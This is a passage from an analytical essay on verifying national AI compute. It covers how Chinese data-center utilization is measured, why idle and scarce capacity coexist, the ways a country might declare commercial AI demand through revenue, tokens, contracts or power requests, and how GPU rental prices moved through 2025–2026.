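心智观察所 distinguishes five measures that Chinese operators call utilization: the share of rack positions that hold equipment (the racking rate), the share of equipment that is switched on, the load on the chips, the useful output of training, and the share of capacity that earns money.

The essay also cites a report in the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* about a real center in a western Chinese city, built for about a thousand chips. Less than half of its places held equipment, the installed servers were less than 30% used, and the center cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run. The table uses invented numbers for a similar center, with room for 1,000 chips and 480 installed.

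| Meaning of utilization | In the example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Racked | 480 of 1,000 places hold a chip | 48% |
| Powered on | 384 of 480 installed chips are switched on | 80% |
| Chip load | 120 of 480 chips are busy at an average moment | 25% |
| Useful training output | Work equal to 48 of 480 chips at their theoretical maximum | 10% |
| Paid use | Customers have contracts for 240 of 480 chips | 50% |

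A data center's manager can truthfully report 80% use while a critic truthfully reports 10%, because the manager is counting paid use and the critic is counting chip load. Paid use is higher in this case because customers reserve chips for their busiest hours and leave them idle the rest of the time. A center that gives free computing time to local start-ups may instead have busy chips and almost no income.

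The useful-output score depends on which chips are counted. The 120 busy chips deliver 40% of their theoretical maximum, and CAICT regards 40–50% as good for a training cluster, so an engineer who looked only at running jobs would call the center well run. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a city computing network company, argued at a Shanghai conference in November 2026 that effective use should be the final test because a rented chip may not be finishing any productive work, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*.

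A verifier would care about the definition for a different reason. Of the 1,000 places for chips, 520 are empty, so an estimate based on the size of the building would be more than twice the true capacity. The center has 360 installed chips with no work at an average moment but only 240 without a customer, and it could declare either number as spare capacity.

### Chip utilization outside China

American companies also get much less from their chips than the theoretical maximum. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that its chips achieved 38–43% of their rated speed when it trained the models on up to 16,000 H100s. Google reported about 46% for PaLM, a large model it trained on its own chips in 2022. Both companies have highly skilled engineers and tuned these runs carefully, and the results are in or just below the range that CAICT calls good.

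Chips often run at low load too. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon et al., 2019) studied about 96,000 jobs on a Microsoft cluster in late 2017. Chips assigned to a job were busy only about 52% of the time. Jobs spread over several servers lost time while the chips waited for each other, and some users wrote inefficient code. The hardware is old, but the causes also appear in Tencent's account of lost computing power in China, which includes slow networks, fragmented memory and gaps between the stages of answering a request.

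If an American company kept every chip busy with training runs as efficient as Meta's, it would score about 40% on useful output. China's 30% looks much less alarming compared with 40% than with 100%. The comparison is rough because Zhang may not have measured speed the way Meta did.

郭 compares China's 36.8% with an expected vacancy rate of 1% in North American data centers, where customers have already leased 95% of the capacity under construction. But vacancy measures rented space, and a tenant can rent a hall and leave its chips half idle, so the fair Chinese comparison is the racking rate. Sinnet, a listed Chinese data center and cloud company, had racked only about 60% of its places in 2025, when it added a record 26,000 cabinets and lost about 759 million yuan. That suggests a real difference between the two countries, at least for weaker Chinese operators. The United States has no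 published national count of chip-hours comparable to CAICT's, so nobody can say how large the difference in chip use is.

### Why full and empty centers exist side by side

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost no chip in the company's cloud was idle. Executives have an incentive to say this on an earnings call, and chips that customers have reserved but aren't using may count as in use, but other evidence also points to a shortage. 吕 (2026) reported in *WAIC观察* that on 19 July 2026 Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because requests were close to the limit of its clusters. Paratera, which rents out computing power, says it runs at 90–95% of capacity and has orders booked until 2028.

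The Chinese press now treats a shortage of computing power alongside idle capacity as normal. 半月谈 (2026), a magazine run by the state news agency Xinhua, attributed the situation in *算力供给* to a mismatch between resources and needs. CAICT's *算力经济发展研究报告* (2025) reported that the demand-side gap was still widening in the same year for which the institute put utilization at 36.8%. 郭 cites a market forecast that China would need about 2.58 million PFLOPS of high-end AI computing in 2026, more than the 2.185 million it had at midyear.

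Customers want particular chips. 郭 finds that centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are close to full and have sold their planned expansions in advance, while most centers with lesser brands stand idle. A national total in PFLOPS adds up the capacity of all these centers as if their chips were interchangeable. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) describes the same division between scarce advanced capacity and underused lower- and mid-tier chips.

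Software causes much of the trouble with the lesser brands. For years, developers have built their tools around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and most AI code is written for it. A company that switches to another maker's chips has to adapt its model, rewrite some basic operations and retrain its engineers, and the chips may still run slower than specified. 心智观察所 argues that most Chinese chips can run large models but not nearly as efficiently as CUDA allows, and that customers weigh the savings on rent against the cost of switching. A cluster of 1,000 chips with slow connections and crude scheduling may do less work than 200 well-tuned chips. Tencent Cloud estimates that losing 0.1% of the data packets sent between chips can cut a training cluster's efficiency by about half.

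Government-backed centers are especially at risk of sitting idle because officials tacitly ordered many of them to prefer domestic hardware after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime told Pan that domestic chips worked with only certain models, so companies that wanted to use foreign models had to find Nvidia chips elsewhere.

Some centers are also in the wrong place. In 2022 Beijing launched the Eastern Data, Western Computing programme to move heavy computing to western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. 郭 compares each region's share of AI computing capacity in June 2026 with market estimates of its share of demand.

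| Region | Share of capacity | Share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Center | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| Northeast | 0.9% | 3% |

If total demand equalled total capacity and no work crossed regional borders, the west would have idle chips equal to 21.6% of the national total, and the other three regions would be short by the same amount. That is a large share, but far less than the 63% of chip-hours that CAICT found unused, and in practice some eastern work does go west, so distance can be only one of several causes.

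Distance matters most for inference. CAICT says a text conversation requires a response within about 50 milliseconds and image or video generation within 200, while the network delay from some regions to Shanghai is as much as 100 milliseconds. Training can run anywhere with enough power, so many centers in western China were reasonable plans in 2023, when investors expected hundreds of companies to train large models. Capable open models such as DeepSeek's then made this training unnecessary for most of those companies. Of 144 companies that had registered models with the authorities in 2024, only about 10% were still investing in large-scale training, according to Sixth Tone. Conventional centers take two to three years to build, so many opened after their intended customers had changed their plans.

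Western sites with good connections can still succeed. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, has cheap electricity and is close to Beijing. DeepSeek, Huawei, Alibaba and Apple are among the companies that have gone there or to two other western hubs. 郭's breakdown shows that operators matter as much as geography. The best centers of about a thousand chips run at 60–85%, while most state-owned or western ones of the same size run at 25–45%. Clusters of 10,000 chips or more have filled over 70% of their places, but their servers are only 25–40% used.

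Demand also varies by the hour. Zheng told the Shanghai conference that capacity is tight at peak times and idle at others because operators do not offer the off-peak discounts that electricity suppliers often do. A center that serves office workers may be full at 11 a.m. and almost empty at 3 a.m., and its daily average does not show either extreme.

Other halls are empty because their owners cannot get chips. 赛格大道 estimates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while demand for domestic AI chips is at least 4.2 million. One new hall in western China was designed for 100,000 domestic chips but had less than 20% of them installed. Most statistics would count it as badly underused, though it contains very little unused compute.

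Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad, where they can use Nvidia chips that American rules keep out of China. In the Malaysian state of Johor, Chinese money accounts for about a third of $49 billion of investment in computing centers, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has invested more than $2.1 billion. As of September 2026, American export controls did not forbid Chinese engineers from using those chips remotely, though 赛格大道 says this access is narrowing. A verifier who compared each country's chips with its own economy would find a large surplus in Malaysia that serves customers in China.

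Local officials' incentives explain why building went on after the low figures became public. Beijing wants the country to be self-sufficient in computing, and the industry ministry's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* set national numerical targets for 2023 to 2025. Local governments measure their progress in investment, racks and PFLOPS, while companies care about chip-hours and the cost of answering a request. Officials can therefore count a finished center as a success even if its operator loses money. Subsidies also reward construction. Hunan province pays 10% of the equipment and software costs of larger centers, up to 20 million yuan. President Xi Jinping rebuked local leaders, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. Ma (2026),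 in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, reads the 2026 energy plan as an attempt to have the centers absorb surplus wind and solar power, a purpose unrelated to AI customers.

Private speculation added to the excess. Investors with no knowledge of the industry built data centers quickly and then looked for tenants. Pingzhi Information, a digital-reading company that moved into AI servers, signed computing orders worth more than 2.2 billion yuan, but only three of the nine winning bids it announced had become formal contracts.

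### Pooling and reselling spare capacity

The central government has responded by restricting new centers and trying to sell existing capacity through shared networks. In October 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that companies should in principle build no new large data centers outside the national hubs. The Strategist reports that Beijing also wants every center to reach at least 60% utilization and bars new large ones from cities whose existing centers run below 50%. Whether a center meets the 60% target depends on how utilization is defined. The example center above would pass if its managers reported the share of chips switched on, but it would fail on the other four measures.

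To pool computing power, each center reports its free chips to a platform. Customers submit jobs to the platform, which sends each job and its data to a center that can run it. By July 2026 the national monitoring and scheduling platform had connected about 70% of the country's AI computing resources, according to 科技四少. 郭 describes another system of linked national, regional and industry nodes that had connected 578 pools of computing resources in all 31 mainland provinces.

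Cities also run their own platforms. By July 2025 Shanghai's platform offered more than 18,000 PFLOPS, including capacity in Changsha and Karamay, in the far northwest. Joining a platform makes a center's spare capacity easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee customers. The platform in Wuxi, near Shanghai, had gathered 3,555 PFLOPS from 20 centers, but CAICT reports that it had served only 17 companies, for a total of about 24 million yuan. The thousand-chip center in the west costs more than that to run each year.

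Distance is less of an obstacle to training than it once was. In a test by the state telecom company China Unicom, data centers 300 kilometers apart trained a model together at more than 95% of the efficiency of a single cluster. China Mobile reported over 98% for a model with 70 billion parameters.

郭 notes that efficiency drops sharply when a network combines different makers' chips, because the chips divide work into different-sized pieces and need different software. A platform that lists a thousand idle chips of five brands may therefore be unable to offer a thousand-chip cluster. Yicai Global quotes Zheng making a related point, that a country can have enough chips in total and still lack what a particular customer needs.

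The scheduling platform's records may matter more for an agreement on AI than its sales. They could give Beijing a better count of Chinese chips and their use than any outsider has, but about 30% of the country's AI computing was still outside the system in mid-2026.

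## What could a country declare as its commercial AI demand?

A government with more chips than its customers need would look for the measure of demand that justifies the most chips. It could report AI revenue, tokens processed, chip-hours rented, contracts for future computing power, or the electricity developers have requested for new data centers. Private companies hold most of these figures, and a government could raise any of them substantially without breaking a rule.

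### Revenue, tokens and chip-hours

A country could declare its total AI revenue. A verifier could partly audit that figure, because listed companies report revenue to regulators and tax authorities see the revenue of other companies. Estimates for 2025 show that the choice of definition alone can change the total by a factor of 40. Revenue also leaves out the use of free chatbots and of open models that companies download and run on their own servers.

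The amount of computing behind each dollar of revenue depends on price. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers. A rival that sold the same service on the same chips for a quarter of the price would have revenue of about $4.1 billion, so a verifier who judged need by revenue would allow it a quarter as many chips. A state could also inflate its revenue by having two of its companies each buy $1 billion of AI services from the other. Both would deliver the services, and national revenue would rise by $2 billion without any outside customer.

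AI developers count tokens on their own servers, and outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish. MacCarthy cites an estimate of 438.6 trillion tokens a day worldwide. Google was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion a month in May 2026, or about 103 trillion a day, across all its services, including free ones. Token counts normally cover inference but not training.

Converting tokens into chips is difficult because the number of tokens a chip handles each second varies widely. At 1,000 tokens a second, the worldwide total keeps about 5.1 million chips busy, and at 10,000 it keeps about half a million busy. The rate depends on the size of the model, the length of its answers and how many requests a chip handles at once, so a state could defend a wide range of conversion rates. A company can also raise its token count with real computing work, by making its chatbot's answers longer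 or running AI agents all night on tasks of little value.

Chip-hours are closer to what a verifier needs than revenue is. Cloud companies know from their billing how many they have rented out, and no chip can work more than 24 hours a day, so a total above the installed capacity would be plainly wrong. A total below that limit can still count resold capacity twice, as revenue figures can.

The main omission from a count of rentals is the chips that companies use for their own products. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft gives chips to its Copilot assistant before it serves customers of its cloud business, Azure. Copilot is a commercial product, but its chip-hours would not be counted. Governments can also raise declared demand by paying for rentals themselves. A ministry that gave universities and start-ups vouchers for a billion chip-hours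 a year would add the equivalent of 114,000 chips, even if many recipients reserved chips and ran nothing on them.

### Computing power that has no customer

The largest gap in all three measures is the compute that AI developers use to train models and run experiments, because no customer pays for it directly. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models in the first half of 2026, four times what it spent on serving customers.

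The $9.7 billion probably includes some costs other than compute, because another report on the same prospectus put Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense at $8.9 billion. If that smaller figure is the total and includes the $2.4 billion, 73% of the spending was still on work without a customer. At the $2 per chip-hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100, $2.4 billion would rent about 275,000 chips for the half-year, and the remaining $6.5 billion would rent about 750,000. A verifier who counted only customers' use as commercial need would conclude that Anthropic had about 750,000 chips too many, even if all of them were in use.

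Counting research as demand avoids that false alarm but makes the declaration almost useless. Only the company knows how much compute its researchers use, and its sales don't limit how much they could use. A state with 300,000 unexplained chips could declare all of them as research and hide a banned training run among them.

### Contracts as forecasts

Companies order computing power years ahead, so a government could offer signed contracts as proof of demand. The buyers and sellers hold these contracts and often publish little about the terms. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the known deals at face value, including amounts that are only upper limits. OpenAI's deals total $730.4 billion and Anthropic's total $671.5 billion, so most of the contracted demand depends on two companies' expectations.

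Anthropic has disclosed its terms in the most detail. It expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, according to a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September 2026. About 80% of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported.

| Partner | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Neither side can cancel, except after a default |
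| Google | $111.1 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely cancelable with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Cancelable only if Microsoft fails to fix a serious breach |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not reported |

The rows add up to $518 billion only if xAI's maximum is counted in full, so the total that Anthropic gave as a minimum includes a maximum. An earlier version of the xAI deal shows that such a contract can commit the buyer to much less than its full value. In May, SpaceX, xAI's parent, disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Either side could leave with 90 days' notice, so at any moment Anthropic was committed to about $3.75 billion, a twelfth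 of the nearly $45 billion total.

Reports in the autumn of 2026 gave very different totals for Anthropic. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave the figure in the title. An amendment that Anthropic filed on 10 November gave $900.9 billion, which covers all its purchase and lease obligations through 2045, most of them for computing. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. A state could truthfully declare either the $475 billion total or the $900.9 billion total, which is almost twice as large.

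Anthropic's contracts all record what it expects to need. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. Because buying too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay, he said, it plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to do better about nine times in ten. A bolder company might order enough for its most hopeful forecast, and a verifier could not tell from the contracts which approach a company had taken.

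Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less with Anthropic than it has committed to spend on cloud services. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little notice. In June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion in revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned, roughly 2% of its $475 billion in cloud purchase commitments.

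OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and its figures have changed more often. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026 the company was telling investors it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030 (Fortune, 2026). In a presentation it prepared in July, the figure was $856 billion (Stan, 2026).

| Date | OpenAI's figure | Period | Average per year |
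|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | $1.4 trillion | Eight years | $175 billion |
| February 2026 | $600 billion | To 2030 | $120 billion |
| July 2026 | $856 billion | 2026 to 2030 | $171 billion |

The averages assume five years for the second and third rows. On that basis, the July plan is almost back to the November 2025 pace, although the totals are very different. Stan cautions that the February figure covered compute and the July one covered computing power and infrastructure, so part of the 43% rise may reflect a change of definition. The July plan also assumed that revenue would grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, so a government that declared OpenAI's plans as national demand would be relying on that forecast too.

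### Suppliers that finance their customers

Contracts are weaker evidence of demand when the seller supplies some of the buyer's money. In April 2026 Amazon committed to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic, $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion tied to milestones, according to the investment site inter.capital. In return, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. In a similar deal, AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock and to supply computing capacity worth more than $20 billion. In each deal the seller may provide up to about a quarter of the price.

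If a chipmaker invests $5 billion in a start-up that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $5 billion in sales and the country's contracted demand rises by the same amount, although no outside customer has paid for anything. The chipmaker has effectively exchanged chips for shares. That can be a good trade if the start-up later finds customers, and Amazon and AMD presumably expect Anthropic to keep growing. But the contract is not evidence that those customers exist.

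Supplier support can also shrink quickly. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but took a $30 billion stake instead in early 2026, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Nvidia had also proposed to guarantee up to $250 billion of the financing for an OpenAI data center in Ohio. In August it cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion, according to Patrizio (2026), *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. The smaller guarantee backs a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts on a campus planned for 8, according to Lilly (2026), *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*. The renegotiation removed at least $130 billion of support for one site while demand for AI services was still growing.

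A state-owned bank could finance all of a country's cloud companies in the same way. The loans and contracts would be real, and neither would violate a limit on training runs.

### Requests for electricity

Utilities and grid operators hold data center developers' applications for power. These applications leave out sites that generate their own electricity and include ordinary data centers with few AI chips. They also include what utilities call phantom data centers, among them the duplicate requests that MacCarthy noted. A developer who plans one 300-megawatt site and applies to four utilities adds 1,200 megawatts to the national queue. This is legal, and it is limited only by the number of utilities and the cost of applying.

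Utilities have begun to purge their waiting lists by imposing new requirements on applicants. A country with a single national grid operator could find duplicate applications more easily, but a foreign verifier would have to rely on that operator to report them.

Many projects that are not duplicates also fail. In 2026, 47 large data center projects had fallen through by October, and Bernstein analysts thought only about 35% of planned facilities feasible, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026). The Week's *Data centers* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that developers might complete only half of planned capacity in the near term. First-time developers are behind almost half of the American data center pipeline, but experienced companies have trouble too. After regulators blocked a gas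 pipeline for its Project Jupiter site in New Mexico, Oracle gave formal notice that events beyond its control might delay or stop the project.

The research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells its own forecasts of data center construction, rejects claims that half of the data centers due in 2026 are late. It blames those claims on forecasters who take every announcement at face value. The two sides may be calculating the late share from different totals. Suppose developers announce 100 gigawatts, of which only 40 were ever realistic, and 36 of those are on schedule. A critic could report that 64% of announced capacity is missing, while SemiAnalysis could report that 10% of realistic capacity is late. A government that used announcements as its declared demand would count all 100 gigawatts, including the 60 that were never realistic.

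### Microsoft's 12 gigawatts

Even for finished data centers, electricity is a poor guide to AI computing. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had about 12 gigawatts of data center capacity, of which only about 2 gigawatts served AI chips. Most of the rest is for general-purpose computing. According to 李's *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*, Microsoft plans to exceed 38 gigawatts by 2032, with about a third for AI. One of its largest projects, near Atlanta, will grow past a gigawatt in the next few years and mainly house ordinary processors.

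The smaller figure is consistent with an investigation that the Guardian published in August with the technology writer Ed Zitron. International Business Times' *Microsoft Is Significantly Behind Its Own Targets For AI Chip Deployment* (2026) reports that internal documents showed Microsoft had installed 2.2 million AI chips, less than half of what some analysts had projected. In *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026), Zitron calculates that those chips represent 1.993 gigawatts, or about 906 watts each. An analyst who divided all 12 gigawatts by 906 watts would estimate that Microsoft had 13 million AI chips, six times the number in the documents.

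The count could also be too low. Microsoft rejected the Guardian's report, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026), and Zitron could not establish whether the documents included chips set aside for OpenAI. Microsoft's 38-gigawatt plan also excludes the computing power it rents from companies such as CoreWeave.

### Chips bought but not yet installed

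Some chips sit unused because their owners have nowhere to install them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company might have chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" for lack of power, Benzinga reported.

Zitron believes this is true of the whole industry. He argues that almost all of Nvidia's revenue growth comes from speculative purchases by cloud companies that then take years to install the chips. He estimates that more than $200 billion of chips are in warehouses and points to over $374 billion that companies list as "construction in progress". That category also covers unfinished buildings and power equipment, so chips would have to make up more than half of it to reach $200 billion.

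The companies blame a shortage of finished, powered buildings. According to 李, Microsoft had to limit new cloud subscriptions in parts of the United States and Europe and lost business to competitors. It had paused some projects in early 2025 because its finance chief, Amy Hood, feared overbuilding, and many of its executives later regretted the pause. In July 2026 Nadella said Microsoft was bringing capacity online faster than ever.

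The Microsoft evidence gives Zitron some support. The Guardian reported that the company had planned to install 1.8 million chips by the end of 2024, so 2.2 million in mid-2026 is slow progress for its level of spending. But a company that replaces old chips with much faster ones can add a lot of compute while its chip count barely changes. Amazon also appears to be adding chips faster than Microsoft. Its chief executive gave a rate in October of one chip every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year. Amazon also installs chips of its own design, though, so this rate doesn't settle the argument about Nvidia.

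Zitron complains in an earlier article in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, that the hyperscalers don't disclose how many data centers they have built or how much capacity they have. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether chips usually sit unused for months or for years. Either way, a verifier who compared chip sales with rented chip-hours would find a surplus, which might be caused by a delay in connecting a data center to electricity.

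### Programmes that governments size themselves

When a government pays for data centers, it can choose their size first and look for users afterwards. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, roughly four times as many as in the computing centers it was already supporting. It sized the sites for the very large models it hoped Europeans would train at home. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, which showed that many groups wanted to build or host a subsidized center, but not how many would pay for time on one. The original plan allowed for up to five sites, or about 500,000 chips, and their main declared purpose would be training.

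The Gulf states are building largely for foreign users. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, beginning with a 1-gigawatt project for OpenAI and its partners. At Microsoft's 906 watts per chip, 5 gigawatts would power about 5.5 million chips, or one for every two residents of the Emirates. The American government explained the scale by saying that nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, aims to build 1 gigawatt with AMD and Cisco by 2030. A verifier who compared either country's chips with its domestic economy would find a large surplus. To check that the surplus serves foreign users, the verifier would need records from customers in dozens of other countries.

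India's programme is much smaller and depends on a subsidy. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) and a target of at least 10,000 chips. Suppliers offered more than that in the first round of bidding, and by late 2025 the government had arranged access to about 38,000. Start-ups and researchers could rent one for about 65 rupees (roughly 75 cents) an hour, well under half the $2 price used above. If the chips were fully used at that price, it would show that Indian researchers want cheap computing power, but not how much they would buy at cost.

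All these governments could truthfully declare that they need the chips, because each wants either computing power under its own control or to become a supplier of it. Iranian officials similarly described independence in nuclear fuel as a need. If a verifier accepts that kind of need, no number of chips would count as a surplus.

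## How quickly does the balance of demand and capacity change?

Even an honest declaration of demand goes out of date. In early 2025 China had more AI chips for rent than customers wanted. A year later customers in China and the United States could not find enough, and by late November 2026 some American owners were cutting prices again. These changes show up in rents, because owners of idle chips lower their prices and customers who cannot find chips offer more.

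### Rents from 2025 to 2026

The glut was clearest in China. In the March 2025 article that spread the 80% figure, Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review reported that a server with eight H100 chips rented for 75,000 yuan a month, down from a peak of about 180,000. At seven yuan to the dollar, the price fell from about $4.40 to $1.80 per chip-hour.

Rents apparently fell further before they recovered. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cites a Chinese supplier who said H100 rents had risen to 80,000 to 90,000 yuan from 50,000 to 60,000, with occasional earlier lows of 40,000 to 50,000. TrendForce does not state the unit, but the figures fit a monthly rent for an eight-chip server. The recovery was probably smaller than these figures suggest, since the midpoints of the two main ranges give a 55% rise, while other sources in the same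 article put the rise since October 2025 at 20–30%. The newer rents include the cost of rack space, which may explain part of the difference.

American prices began rising at about the same time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the rent on a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The firm surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual transactions. It also sells price data and arranges some rentals, so it benefits from an active market. But Carmen Li, whose company Silicon Data publishes competing indices, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that on-demand rents for every major Nvidia chip had gone up 15–20% since January.

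SemiAnalysis reported that by March customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. AI agents and image and video generators accounted for much of the new demand, and the growth in demand also made it more expensive to add supply. Memory chips became several times more expensive within a year, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data center operators delayed or abandoned projects. AI developers also renewed the leases on their older chips, which kept those chips off the market.

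Cloud companies raised their list prices one after another. TrendForce's *AI Compute Prices Rise Across China* (2026) dates the first increase to 22 January, when Amazon raised the price of servers used to train large models by 15%, its first such rise in almost 20 years. Alibaba and Baidu raised prices by up to 34% and 30% from 18 April, and Tencent by about 5% from 9 May. On 21 April, Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported that major Chinese model developers and cloud companies were slowing their services and limiting access as well as raising prices. Meanwhile, many chips from lesser brands in local Chinese centers were still idle.

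Rental prices rose much faster for newer chips than for the H100. In *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026), Nvidia's Blackwell generation rented for $4.08 an hour in April, 48% more than two months before. Another post by Tunguz tracks the price of one Blackwell chip, the B200, on an index compiled by the company Ornn. The table adds autumn figures from *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a story by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press. The August price and the peak are calculated from the percentage changes in that story.

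| Date in 2026 | Rent for a B200, per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 |
| April | $4.95 |
| Late August | about $6.10 |
| 8 November (peak) | about $9.95 |
| 23 November | $9.07 |

The rent more than quadrupled in eight months and then fell 9% in two weeks. Rents for other chips fell further from their autumn peaks, by 16% for the H200 and 24% for the B300, another Blackwell chip.

### The turn in November 2026

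Few sellers seem to have expected the fall. Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia models by 17–21% from 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026). SemiAnalysis was still recording rising rents a few weeks before late November, when it told clients that SpaceX had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. Small customers had been paying a premium because chips were scarce, but after the cut they paid about the same rate as SpaceX's largest customers, Anthropic and Google.

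Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX offered them to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the H200's market price on 23 November. In April, by contrast, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that long-term contracts could cost more than on-demand rental, because some companies would pay extra to be sure of having chips later.

In the same weeks, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who said AI start-ups were quietly trying to sublet servers they had rented. SemiAnalysis had also seen renters subletting parts of their clusters in the spring, but those renters were profiting from a shortage. An analyst who only counted sublet chips would have seen little difference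 between the two periods.

"Glut" is too strong a word for November. The B200 still cost almost four times as much as in early March, and SemiAnalysis expected new Blackwell data centers to earn good returns at SpaceX's reduced prices. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that the company's average rent was rising. He said that deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk has an interest in reporting higher rents, but the split he described is consistent with the price cuts, which applied to small clusters.

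Rental indices also differ on the level of prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an average of $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. A month later, Ornn's index put the H200 at $6.53. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. That difference is unlikely to more than double the rent, so the indices probably cover different kinds of contract. List prices can also lag the market because, according to SemiAnalysis, providers usually hold on-demand prices fixed for long periods and change them only when their chips are nearly all rented or too many sit idle.

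### Tokens, new chips and cheaper answers

Three quantities multiply to give the compute that customers need:

compute needed = tasks × tokens per task × chip-hours per token

Each can change several-fold in a year, and they don't all move in the same direction.

The product of the first two is the number of tokens processed. China's National Data Administration counted about 100 billion a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion by March 2026, or about 28-fold growth a year. Growth had slowed by the end of that period. Gasgoo's *Not Hype, the Compute Shortage Is Real* (2026) reports a rise of just over 40% between the end of 2025 and March 2026, which would be about fourfold a year if it continued. It also reports seven- to eightfold growth in the year to April on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. A planner in spring 2026 could have used any of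 these rates. Over two years, the slowest gives 16-fold growth and the fastest almost 800-fold.

Daily token use of ByteDance's Doubao models passed 120 trillion in March, according to Gasgoo. If China's national count includes all of those tokens, Doubao accounts for about 85% of it, and a change in one company's products could substantially shift the country's declared demand.

Chip-hours per token have fallen quickly, but nobody publishes a reliable series for the whole industry, so the nearest substitute is price. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. Smaller models,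 better software and cheaper chips contribute to such falls, but so do lower profit margins, so the compute per answer probably shrinks more slowly than the price.

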